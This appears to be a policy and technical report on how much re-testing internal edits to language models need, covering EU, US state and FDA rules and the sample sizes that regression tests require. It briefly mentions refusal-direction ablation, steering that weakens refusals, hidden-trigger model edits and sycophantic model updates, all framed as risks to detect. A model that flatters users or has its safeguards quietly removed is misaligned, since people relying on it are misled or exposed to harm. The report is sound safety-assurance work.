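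The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a chapter written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 14 times the number used to train the 8-billion-parameter model above. So the chapter doesn't cover the retailer, but it would cover a signatory that made the flattery edit to its own leading model.

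In this chapter, one model may have many versions, such as those fine-tuned for different purposes or with different safeguards. A steered version would fit this description. The developer has to list the versions it puts on the market, and explain how their risks and safeguards differ, in a Model Report for the Commission's AI Office.

Like METR's template, Measure 1.2 provides for two levels of testing, with light tests at trigger points and full assessments. Each developer chooses its trigger points and has to justify them. Samwald and colleagues suggest defining them by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the compute used to run the model, or the model's tools and opportunities to act. Their examples don't include internal edits.

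In a full assessment, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the steps. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for preparing, running and analysing most of the evaluations, so doing all this after every edit would take about four weeks each time. But the developer doesn't have to repeat any part of an earlier assessment that still holds, so a full assessment under the Code can be much less than full revalidation.

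A developer must do a full assessment before a model's first release, and again in the circumstances described in Measure 7.6. The Model Report contains the developer's case that the systemic risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this case has been "materially undermined". One such ground is a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances, for instance through further post-training. This trigger is broader than those in most developers' own policies because it includes propensities.

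As in METR's template, a developer that deliberately makes such a change must finish the full assessment and the updated report before release. Other updates are due within a reasonable time.

The duty depends on what the developer has grounds to believe, which leaves a gap. A developer that tested Xiong and colleagues' JSON vector only for valid JSON would have seen no evidence of its effect on safety. Light tests after each edit would close most of this gap, and so would a well-written Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires the developer to list foreseeable conditions under which its case for acceptable risk would no longer hold. The developer could write that the case fails if the model answers more than 2% of a fixed set of harmful requests. A single measurement after an edit would then show whether an update is due.

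The edit to reduce flattery probably doesn't trigger Measure 7.6 automatically, even though it is meant to change a propensity. Samwald and colleagues want developers to interpret the chapter in light of systemic risk, and it is hard to see how less flattery would make a catastrophe more likely. An edit that increased flattery is a less clear case, because they list public mental health among the areas developers should consider when looking for systemic risks, and a flattering model with hundreds of millions of users could affect it. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update less than three months before the Code appeared.

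A second rule in Measure 7.6 is stricter about small changes. Developers must update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, but can skip this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. That exemption doesn't include the word "materially", so on a literal reading, a developer would lose it after any edit that changed a propensity even slightly. To skip the update, the developer would then need another exemption, such as showing that the edited version is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed.

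### Testing whether the edited version is "similarly safe"

For that purpose, Appendix 2 of the Code allows a developer to compare a "similarly safe or safer" model with a safe reference model. The reference model must either have passed a full assessment, with its report delivered to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to doubt its safety. The Code presumes that developers know the models they built well enough. A signatory's validated baseline model would normally qualify.

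The developer then applies three conditions to each systemic risk separately. METR adapted these conditions for its template, but the rough assessment of the flattery edit below uses the Code's own version.

| Condition in Appendix 2.2 | The flattery edit |
|---|---|
| The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about | Probably met, since fewer compliments open no new route to a weapon or a cyberattack |
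| On light benchmarks, the edited version scores no higher than the reference, apart from negligible error or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk | Probably met, since steering away from praise teaches the model no new skill |
| No known difference, including in propensities and safeguards, could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think it has risen | Unknown until the developer has tested refusals and resistance to misuse |

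The allowance for error in the benchmark condition is essential. If the baseline answers 305 of 500 cybersecurity questions correctly and the edited version answers 309, the difference could easily be chance. A developer that ran ten such benchmarks on two equally capable versions would expect the edited one to score slightly higher on about half of them. The condition is also one-sided, like the European thresholds for bank capital. An edit that made the model worse at everything would pass. That is reasonable for catastrophic risk, but it doesn't protect a company whose assistant no longer gives the correct refund terms.

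The flattery edit could fail the condition about known differences. Now that Xiong and colleagues and Li and colleagues have published their measurements, a developer can hardly say that nobody could foresee steering affecting refusals. Samwald and colleagues also expect a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information. A careful developer would therefore test refusals before relying on this condition.

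If an edit raises the share of requests for help with weapons that a model answers from 2% to 10%, it probably fails for chemical and biological risks, because refusals are one of the main safeguards against them. It might still pass for the risk of people losing control of the model, if tests of that risk showed no change. The developer would have to do more work on the weapons risk but would not have to start again on everything else.

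If the edited version passes on a risk, the developer doesn't have to bring in independent outside evaluators for that risk or give them free access to monitor the model after release. If it passes on every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update. The developer still has to justify the comparison in its Model Report. Passing doesn't formally remove the duty to carry out a full assessment when Measure 7.6 applies, but an edit that met all three conditions for every risk is very unlikely to have undermined the case for acceptable risk.

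The rules for the reference model also offer some protection against gradual drift. A version that relied on the comparison to skip outside evaluation hasn't gone through the full process, so on the most natural reading it can't serve as the reference for the next edit. After ten edits, the developer would still compare the latest version with the last one it fully assessed. If the reference loses its status, perhaps because of a newly discovered danger, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

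### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on how a company uses AI, not on how much compute went into the model. They cover systems in areas such as employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider has to carry out a conformity assessment to check whether it meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. In most of these areas, the provider does the assessment itself.

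In the Act as adopted in 2024, a change made after release is a "substantial modification" if it meets two tests:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the original conformity assessment.
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

The system then needs a new conformity assessment. This is the European rule that comes closest to treating a changed product as a new one.

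A shop's customer-service assistant isn't normally a high-risk system. But suppose the retailer also sells software that uses the same model to summarise and rank job applications, and adds the flattery vector because the summaries overpraise every applicant. The edit probably isn't a substantial modification if it only makes the summaries drier, but it probably is if it also changes who reaches the shortlist and pushes accuracy below the level in the system's documentation. The retailer can't tell from the vector which has happened, so it has to rerun at least some of its tests to find out whether the law requires a new assessment.

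*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by the European think tank CERRE, also uses a hiring system as a worked case. Its other cases include a medical device and a general-purpose system to which someone adds agentic capabilities.

Responsibility can move to whoever makes the change. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that companies take on a provider's obligations if they substantially modify or repurpose someone else's system for a high-risk use. This rule has no compute threshold. A company could therefore steer an open model using compute 150 million times below the threshold for becoming the model's provider, and still become the provider of the hiring system built on it.

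These obligations are not yet in force for most high-risk systems. Lawmakers postponed the start date for the listed areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Mills and the law firm Arthur Cox both report.

The exception for planned changes could be very useful for internal edits. A provider that describes a change in its technical documentation during the original assessment can make that change later without a new assessment. The Act makes this explicit for systems that keep learning after release, but its general definition also excludes changes the provider planned. The seller of the hiring software could assess it from the start with the flattery vector at strengths between 0 and −2, then adjust the strength within that range. It couldn't reasonably claim to have planned an edit if it had written only that it might "improve the tone from time to time".

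### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of the same idea for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer ordinarily needs a separate authorisation for each significant change to a device. The law firm Foley's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that a predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer make preapproved modifications without one. The FDA reviews the plan with the device's marketing application.

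The FDA issued its final guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024 and a further version in August 2025. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) found that the December text barely changed the draft's list of suitable modifications or the required parts of a plan, although the FDA widened the title from machine learning to AI in general. Under the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), a plan has three parts. A retailer could copy this format for its assistant, even though the assistant isn't a medical device.

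| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer provides | A retailer's equivalent for the flattery edit |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The changes it plans to make to the device | Subtract one named vector at layer 18, at strengths from 0 to −2 |
| Modification protocol | How it will develop, validate and introduce each change | The tests to run at each new strength, the pass marks, and the steps for switching the vector off |
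| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will control the risks | Less flattery, set against possible curtness, missing advice and weaker refusals |

The FDA also wants manufacturers to consider in the impact assessment how the planned changes affect one another and what they do in combination. This would help a retailer that makes several unrelated edits in a year, because if the plan included them all, the retailer would have to examine their combined effect before making the first.

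Steering suits such a plan better than most changes to a language model do, because the retailer can specify the vector, the layer and the range of strengths exactly. A plan to "retrain on recent conversations" specifies far less. The side effects are harder to specify because the retailer doesn't know all of them, but it can commit to tests broad enough to catch the serious ones. If it later wanted a strength of −4 or a different layer, that edit would fall outside the plan and the retailer would have to justify it separately.

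Writing the plan before the edit also lets the retailer decide how much testing is enough while nobody knows which pass mark the edit will miss. After an edit, the team that made it usually wants to ship it and can easily explain away a small drop in refusals.

Under a predetermined plan, the FDA doesn't require a new submission for each change, but the manufacturer still has to validate every change by the method in the plan. The European exception would work in much the same way if a provider's documentation included tests as well as a description of the change. A description alone would give much weaker assurance.

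### California and New York leave the definition to developers

Two American states have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, and both laws refer to modified models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses nearly the same wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and the New York State Senate lists its effective date as 1 January 2027.

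Both laws apply to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before or when they deploy a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, developers must publish a transparency report. The report, which can be a system card, covers basic matters such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

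Neither legislature defined "substantially modified". Each large developer has to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The laws use compute to decide which models they cover, but not whether a modification is substantial. An edit that used almost no compute could therefore count as substantial in California, even if it fell far below the European Commission's threshold for outside modifiers. But it might not count if the developer's framework mentions only gains in capability.

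Developers know their own models and can revise a poor definition faster than a legislature can, but letting them write the definition also gives them a reason to be vague. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if a large developer doesn't follow its own framework. A promise to file a report after any edit that lowered refusals by two percentage points would be easier to enforce than a promise to file one after "significant changes."

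The laws also require disclosure more than testing. A large developer must summarise the assessments it conducted under its own framework. If that framework calls for only a brief check after an edit, the developer can comply by publishing a summary of that check.

The rules are less clear when outsiders modify a model. A commentary, *More on SB 53*, raises the question of whose modifications count. Under the enacted text, a frontier developer, defined as someone who has trained a frontier model or begun to, must report when it deploys a model. A retailer that only steers someone else's model therefore appears to have no duty to report. The original developer also appears to have no duty to report on the retailer's version unless it deploys that version itself.

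The California and New York laws both address one kind of internal edit more directly. They class an unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. However, an intruder could change the model's behaviour just as much by adding a steering vector to the serving software, without modifying the stored weights.

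## Should every internal edit count as a new model?

Laws and codes give developers a good deal of discretion over when a changed model needs more testing. The simplest way to remove that discretion would be to call every internal edit a new model and repeat the whole validation. But the phrase "new model" conflates the decision about what to call the edited version with the decision about how much to test it.

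*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, quotes a recital of the AI Act under which a high-risk system should count as new and go through a new assessment if a change may affect its compliance with the Act. Under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, a provider's duty to assess risks doesn't depend on the model counting as new. The provider's model remains the same model throughout its life, and the provider must keep assessing its risks.

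It makes sense to separate version numbering from re-testing. Every edit should get a new version number, because assigning one takes almost no effort. Re-testing takes staff and computing time, and its value depends on what the edit could have damaged.

*AI Model Registries* (2024) counts at least fifty models that could be called "GPT-3", an OpenAI language model from 2020, and warns that requiring a new registry entry for every iteration would be an undue burden. It suggests registering families of similar models instead, with each family meeting the reporting standards of its most capable member. Like other rules based on capability, this one would miss a version whose only change was that it stopped refusing harmful requests.

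### Three tests of sameness

In the Ship of Theseus puzzle, a crew replaces a ship's planks one by one until none of the originals is left, and philosophers ask whether it is still the same ship. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare this to an AI model whose parts have all changed but which behaves as before. They conclude that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. A company can still choose a test of sameness that suits its purpose, such as whether the stored file is the same, whether the model behaves the same way, or whether the same safety argument still holds.

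| Change | Same stored file? | Same behaviour? | Same argument for safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering away from flattery | Yes, if the serving software adds the vector; no, if the developer writes it into the biases | Probably similar abilities, but a different tone and perhaps different refusals | Only if refusals and useful advice have held up |
| Editing one fact | No | Nearly, apart from that fact and its neighbours | Usually, unless the argument relies on one of those facts |
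| Ablating the refusal direction | Yes, at run time; no, if the developer edits the weights | Probably similar abilities, but far fewer refusals | No, if refusals were one of the safeguards |
| Changing the system prompt | Yes | Depends on the prompt | Only if the argument didn't rely on an instruction that has gone |

Comparing files is quick and can reveal tampering with the weights. It doesn't help decide what to test, because the same ablation can leave the file untouched or change most of it. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) describes the philosophical version of this test, which counts two objects as identical only if they have the same parts, and prefers a criterion based on function.

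The file test also depends on where the model ends. Pacchiardi and colleagues class steering, along with prompting and tool use, as a technique that doesn't directly modify the underlying model, and fine-tuning as one that does. Yet a developer can produce the same behaviour as steering by writing a constant steering vector into the model's biases, which does modify the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) criticises earlier proposals for measuring modifications without first specifying what the model is, and steering illustrates the problem. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly argues that nobody can measure whether a modification to a software agent is substantial unless somebody defines the boundary of the system's run-time state. For the retailer, the sensible boundary is everything that shapes an answer, including the weights, the vector and its settings, the prompt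 and the filters.

Testing whether the two models behave the same way seems more promising, but the result depends on which behaviour the tester compares. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider two measures. The first adds up the differences between the models' capability profiles, which estimate each model's ability in four broad cognitive domains. If the baseline scores 60, 55, 70 and 65 and the edited model scores 59, 55, 71 and 65, the distance is 2. The second compares the probabilities the two models assign to each option of the same multiple-choice questions. Two models that both score 80% but fail on different questions could have identical profiles but quite different answers.

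Pacchiardi and colleagues lean towards capability profiles, because the law defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can do. By that measure, a model that no longer refuses harmful requests could easily count as the same model. They recognise that risks can change in this way and suggest adding a propensity profile. They leave the details of that profile to future work and the threshold for a "new" model to policymakers.

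Any rule for when an edit creates a new model needs a threshold, because even an unchanged model doesn't always behave the same way. Servers process requests in batches, and the grouping slightly alters how the computer rounds its numbers. When Usama and Qadir (2026) changed only the batches in *Where Did the Update Go?*, 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's open-ended chat replies changed in substance. If the rule required identical replies, an unchanged model would count as new whenever server traffic altered the batches.

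The safety-argument test follows the EU Code's rule that developers must act when their case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds. The company writes down why it considered the baseline fit for use and what evidence supports each claim. After an edit, it asks which of those claims the edit could have made false. The retailer might have relied on three:

- The assistant can't reveal other customers' orders, because the software only ever gives it the current customer's records.
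- It states the refund terms correctly, because it did so in a test.
- It won't help with fraud, because it refused nearly all the fraudulent requests in another test.

A flattery vector can't change which records the software provides, so the claim about orders still holds without a new test. The other two claims depend on how the baseline model behaved, so the retailer has to check them again. If the retailer later gave the assistant access to the whole order database, the claim about orders would no longer hold, even though neither the weights nor the vector had changed.

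Ferrario's criterion comes close to this. Under it, an AI system remains the same if it keeps its intended function, the set of requirements that define proper working, and the level at which it meets them. This is better than comparing every answer because it focuses on the requirements that matter. Taken literally, though, the criterion would count an improved system as a different one. The level also combines many requirements into one figure, so better accuracy could hide weaker refusals. Checking each claim separately avoids both problems.

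The safety-argument test is therefore the best of the three for deciding what to re-test, but how well it works depends on the quality of the argument. It would have missed the sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 update if the argument had covered only what the company already tested.

### The case for revalidating everything

Test results describe the version tested. Xiong and colleagues therefore treat the weights and the steering vector together as the system under test, and write that improvements made by steering "must be rigorously audited for unintended safety externalities". Glass and colleagues and Sun and colleagues also call for testing edited models. None of the three groups asks developers to repeat the entire validation after every edit.

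The principle is correct, but it doesn't show that an edited model needs full revalidation. If a result applied only to an exactly identical system, the batching experiment would mean that most chat results stopped applying within hours. Testers already assume that small differences don't change their conclusions. An edit gives them a specific reason to doubt that assumption, though perhaps only for some conclusions.

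A stronger argument is that an edit can have side effects in areas nobody checks. Usama and Qadir measured what share of the decisions changed by an update were in the area it was meant to change. They tested models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly on multiple-choice questions from eleven fields. When they trained small adapters for a particular field or policy, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were in the intended area.

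That range is less bad than it looks because the intended area is usually a small part of the traffic. In one of their examples, the area covered 8.9% of the questions, and the update changed 23.7% of the decisions there, or 2.1% of all decisions. If such an update also changed 5% of the decisions elsewhere, it would change another 4.6% of all decisions, and only 31% of the changes would be in the intended area.

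Their medical example is more troubling. After a Qwen model was trained on medical questions, its accuracy on non-medical questions rose by 1.1 percentage points, so it would have passed an ordinary regression test. But 9.9% of its non-medical decisions had changed, and 7.7% had switched between right and wrong. These figures imply that about 4.4% went from wrong to right, 3.3% from right to wrong, and 2.2% from one wrong answer to another.

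These updates involved training or fact editing, not steering, so the percentages don't apply to a flattery vector. The result still shows why a steady average isn't enough to judge an update. Repeating the old validation might produce the same reassuring average. Comparing the two versions' decisions one by one is more informative and doesn't require knowing the right answers. Usama and Qadir used such comparisons to certify that an update changed at most 5% of decisions outside its intended area. Their certificates show where decisions changed but not whether the changes were harmful, and a rare but serious failure could fall within that 5%. None of their updates received a certificate for open-ended chat, which is most of what the retailer's assistant does.

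Developers also gain by calling changes minor. Ferrario describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. After an outbreak changed the mix of patients, the provider retrained the system overnight for about a month, added fairness constraints and changed how it explained its decisions. Accuracy stayed stable, and the provider insisted that the system was "the same". Clinicians found that the explanations had become useless for talking to patients' families, and they wanted a full reassessment. The provider had sold the system to twelve institutions, so the answer would affect its other contracts too.

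Written law doesn't always settle such disputes. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes an example report on a model that recommended urgent care in 29.0% of cases before an update and 10.8% after it. The report classes this behaviour as safety-relevant, but notes that the AI Act sets no numerical threshold for a substantial modification.

A rule that every edit counts would formally take this judgement away from the developer, but the developer would still decide how thorough a "full" revalidation was and whether to make the change by some means the rule didn't cover. Making the developer commit itself early is probably more effective. Usama and Qadir have developers publish a hash, a short fingerprint of a text, of the intended area before training, so that nobody can change the area to fit the results. A retailer could simply send its list of tests and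 pass marks to an independent reviewer before anyone builds the vector.

Finally, small edits accumulate. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to add up absolute differences between capability profiles partly for this reason. If one edit lowers a score by 2 points and the next lowers it by 3, the distances sum to the total loss of 5. Usama and Qadir's certificates add up similarly. After four updates that each change at most 5% of decisions outside their intended areas, the total change outside all four areas is at most 20% of the traffic. After ten, the limit is 50%, which makes the guarantee nearly useless.

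This is a good argument for comparing each version with the last fully validated one, as the European anti-splitting rule for banks would suggest, and for fully revalidating the model when the total change gets too large. It doesn't show that the company should fully revalidate the model after every edit.

Full revalidation is hard to avoid when a company doesn't know what the edit was. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that anyone can upload a modified model to the main sharing platforms, which don't verify what was changed. They focus mostly on malicious edits, such as false facts or hidden triggers. A retailer that downloads an "improved" version of its model from a stranger can't tell which of its earlier claims about the model might no longer hold, so it should revalidate all of them.

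### The case against

Many edits take far less time to make than to test. Youssef and colleagues cite figures of almost 170 seconds to change ten facts in a 7-billion-parameter model with MEMIT, and less than 7 seconds with MEND, a method that first trains a helper network. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days the minimum appropriate for most evaluations under the EU Code. A company that made one edit a month and spent 20 business days testing each would be testing for 240 days a year, nearly the whole working year.

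But the Code is about catastrophic risks and lets developers reuse earlier results that still hold, so a shop assistant shouldn't need nearly that much testing. Cost is therefore a strong reason not to repeat every test, but it does little to justify skipping an automated set that can run overnight.

Delay can also do harm, because the faulty version may stay in service during testing. Suppose an assistant gives ten customers a day dangerous advice about a recalled heater, and editing one fact would stop it. Four weeks of full revalidation would make customers less safe by exposing 280 more of them to that advice.

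But the company could instead switch the assistant off for questions about heaters, or release the edit after a short test and finish the remaining tests while watching the answers closely. American bank supervisors allow something similar when a need is urgent. The argument is much weaker when the fault is merely annoying, so the flattery edit can wait for its tests.

The most awkward objection is that the rule could encourage companies to choose worse fixes. If steering requires four weeks of testing and a new line in the system prompt requires none, the retailer's manager will choose the prompt even if steering would have worked better. When the prompt doesn't quite work, someone will add a second instruction, and then a filter that deletes the word "wonderful". The company will have followed the rule but made its system harder to understand. This objection seems decisive against a rule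 limited to internal edits, but not against one that also covers prompts and filters.

### Microsoft's objection to fixed schedules

AI companies have made some of these arguments to governments. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a two-page submission on the draft EU Code, objects to assessments that developers would have had to report every six months. It calls them "not risk-based" and predicts that they would divert safety engineers and researchers to writing redundant documents. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the document to Germany's economics ministry on 10 February 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists.

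Twelve digital-industry associations also found the reporting obligations in the Code's third draft too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. When the final Code appeared in July, Bitkom (2025), a German industry association, welcomed its simplification but still called the testing duties vague and wanted less bureaucracy.

These organisations have an interest in lighter duties, and Microsoft gave no estimate of the staff time involved. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused large technology companies of lobbying to weaken the Code, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*. Still, the complaint about schedules is plausible. Anthropic and the European Banking Authority both found that frequent reviews could crowd out better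 ones. Under the final Code, developers reassess their safety frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework no longer works.

Microsoft objected to updating reports on a fixed schedule, which doesn't justify leaving edits untested. It proposed that developers instead update their reports after "major shifts in a model's risk profile". That is a reasonable trigger, but a company has to test a model to notice a shift, so dropping the fixed schedule makes a short test after each edit more important.

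Microsoft also asked for the Code to cover only what developers can do at the "model layer", and not the surrounding system. It repeated the request in April 2025 in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, arguing that the AI Act already regulates systems separately. But the Act's main testing duties for systems apply to high-risk uses, which don't normally include a shop's chatbot. If steering counts as a system-level technique, as it does on Pacchiardi and colleagues' list, Microsoft's limit could have left steering vectors outside the Code along with prompts and filters. In the final text, Samwald and colleagues instead required developers to test a model in conditions that match its expected use, including similar tools and supporting software, and to give evaluators information such as the system prompt.

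### What about prompts?

A retailer can change the tone of every answer by rewriting its system prompt, and it probably won't revalidate anything. Someone who objects to testing internal edits might ask why adding a steering vector should require more testing. Either the testing required for edits would be excessive, or companies don't test prompt changes enough.

In some ways, the effects of a prompt are easier to predict than those of a steering vector. A reviewer can read "Do not compliment the customer" and guess roughly what it will do, but can't do the same with a list of 4,096 numbers. Developers also train and test their models with many different instructions, so the baseline's results include some evidence about how the model responds to new ones. Those results contain less evidence about the internal states a steering vector can produce, because some of them would never arise from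 ordinary text. It seems fair to ask for somewhat more testing of a new vector than of a modest change in wording.

Despite these differences, the prompt should be tested too. A readable instruction can have unintended side effects. For example, "Keep answers under 50 words" could easily make an assistant leave out a warning about allergens. A prompt may also contain safeguards. Deleting the line that tells the assistant to pass medical questions to a human could matter much more than adding a weak flattery vector, even though it doesn't change the model's weights or activation settings.

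European rules already allow for a new assessment after changes outside a model's weights. Samwald and colleagues list material changes in how a model is used or built into other systems among the possible reasons for one. The recital that Pacchiardi and colleagues quote gives a change of operating system as an example of something that may require a new assessment. Neither text exempts a change because it happens outside the weights.

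So the comparison mostly shows that companies test prompts too little. It also counts against automatic full revalidation of edits, since few people would accept full revalidation for every reworded instruction. The retailer can ask the same question about both kinds of change: which of its claims about the assistant could the change have made false? It could also test the instruction and the vector on the same customer questions and fraudulent requests. If the instruction cuts the compliments just as well and does no more damage, the retailer should probably use it, because a reviewer can read it and anyone can remove it.

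## Which tests should be repeated after an edit, and how large must they be?

The retailer can work out what to test from the claims an edit could have made false, but it still has to decide how thoroughly to test them. Twenty fraudulent requests may be enough to expose a disastrous vector, but they are too few to show that a harmless-looking one is safe.

There is little official guidance on this. NIST, the American standards agency, has released draft guidance for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document that leaves out adversarial testing of safeguards, including automated refusal tests. These tests would have exposed the side effects of Xiong and colleagues' JSON vector.

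### A graded procedure

No regulator or standards body appears to have published a re-testing procedure for internal edits. The steps below combine the bank rules, the EU Code, METR's template and the experiments on side effects. Nobody has tried them as a whole.

1. Record the edit, including its exact strength, the layer, and the versions of the model, prompt and software around it. Write down the pass mark for every test before running any of them.
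2. Test the intended effect at the strength that customers will get.
3. Run a broad, cheap regression test on behaviours the edit was not meant to change.
4. Repeat, at full size, every safety or performance test that supports a claim the edit could have made false. Forecasts of side effects can help decide which to run first.
5. Escalate to full revalidation if the tests produce one of the findings listed below.
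6. Release the edit to a small share of customers first, with a quick way back.
7. In all these comparisons, use the last fully validated version as well as the previous one.

Any one of these findings should lead to full revalidation:

- A test of an important claim fails, and neither a weaker setting nor a different edit solves the problem.
- A serious failure turns up that none of the existing tests cover, which suggests that the tests themselves are out of date.
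- Behaviours with no apparent connection to the edit change a lot, so the developer has probably misunderstood what the edit does.
- The total change since the last full validation exceeds a limit set in advance.
- Nobody can say exactly what the edit was, or the model now has a different job.

The first of these has a parallel in banking, where the Federal Reserve treats it as a possible reason to adjust or redevelop a model if its performance persistently falls outside the bank's thresholds. Where the law requires a new assessment, the company must do one regardless of the test results.

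For the regression test in step 3, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of prompts that combines factual, policy, privacy and bias tests with failures the company has seen before. The company reruns the set whenever the model, the prompt templates or the main documents change, then accepts the new version or goes back to the old one. *RADE* (2026) recommends adding a fresh set of prompts each time. Fresh prompts matter for internal edits because a team that tunes a vector until the model passes the frozen set may have fitted the vector to those prompts.

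*RADE* also suggests a simple statistic for the comparison:

D = the share of requests on which the old and new versions choose different outcomes

For the retailer, the outcomes might be answering, refusing, passing the customer to a human, or issuing a refund. If the two versions produce different outcomes on 30 of 1,000 requests, D is 3%, and somebody reads those 30 changes, some of which may be improvements. D doesn't count an answer that now gives the wrong refund terms, because the outcome is still "answer", so the retailer has to score correctness separately.

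Retesting should also check output formats. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared versions of Anthropic's Claude models on coding tasks and found that one wrote JavaScript when asked for Python and another wrapped its output in unrequested metadata. A human reader might ignore the metadata, but it could crash software that processes the output, such as a shop's order system.

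The retailer should also decide beforehand which failures would stop a release. For example, *Alteron* (2026), a tool for comparing versions of text classifiers, flagged 16 regressions in a pilot with three successive updates and 81 comparisons, and classed 11 of them as serious enough to block release.

### How many prompts does a test need?

Suppose the edited assistant gets 3,000 independent fraudulent requests and helps with none of them. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the retailer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after n trials without a failure is 3/n, so 300 prompts without a failure only rule out rates above about 1%.

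Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a few hundred prompts are quite informative if harmful answers occur 1% of the time, but nearly useless if they are rare. Finding no harmful answers on 520 prompts, the size of the well-known AdvBench test set, is only 1.3 times as likely with a failure rate of 0.05% as with a rate of 0.1%. So a company couldn't use a test of that size to support a claim that it had halved a 0.1% failure rate.

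Detecting an increase takes more prompts than most people expect. If p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates before and after the edit, each version needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The constant 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the 5% level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the stated size (80% power).

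| Change in failure rate | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| 10% to 16% | about 490 |
| 1% to 2% | about 2,300 |
| 10% to 11% | about 14,750 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | about 23,500 |

A retailer that tests with 200 fraud prompts would usually miss a doubling of the failure rate from 1% to 2%. On average it would see two failures before the edit and four after, and chance alone often produces that difference.

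These figures assume that the prompts are independent. If the retailer makes 3,000 prompts by rewording 100 requests in 30 ways each, a model that refuses one wording will tend to refuse the others. With a correlation of 0.2 between wordings of the same request, the 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 3,000/(1 + 29 × 0.2), or roughly 440 independent ones. The limit after a clean result then rises from 0.1% to about 0.7%. Related questions also affect comparisons between real models. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that a benchmark had too few questions to reliably separate four of nine pairs of neighbouring models on a leaderboard. That number rose to six after accounting for the relationship between questions on the same subject.

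Averaging several outputs per prompt also makes small differences easier to detect, because models usually choose their words partly at random. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this randomness typically causes more noise than the choice of questions does. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), taking ten outputs per question instead of one reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%.

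But more outputs per prompt can't make up for too few prompts. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Twenty outputs for each of 96 prompts give a precise estimate of accuracy on those 96 prompts, but the retailer is still quite uncertain how accurate the model will be on the other questions customers ask.

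### Giving both versions the same prompts

The table assumes that each version gets a separate set of prompts. Giving both versions the same prompts is usually better, because then only the prompts on which their results differ affect the comparison.

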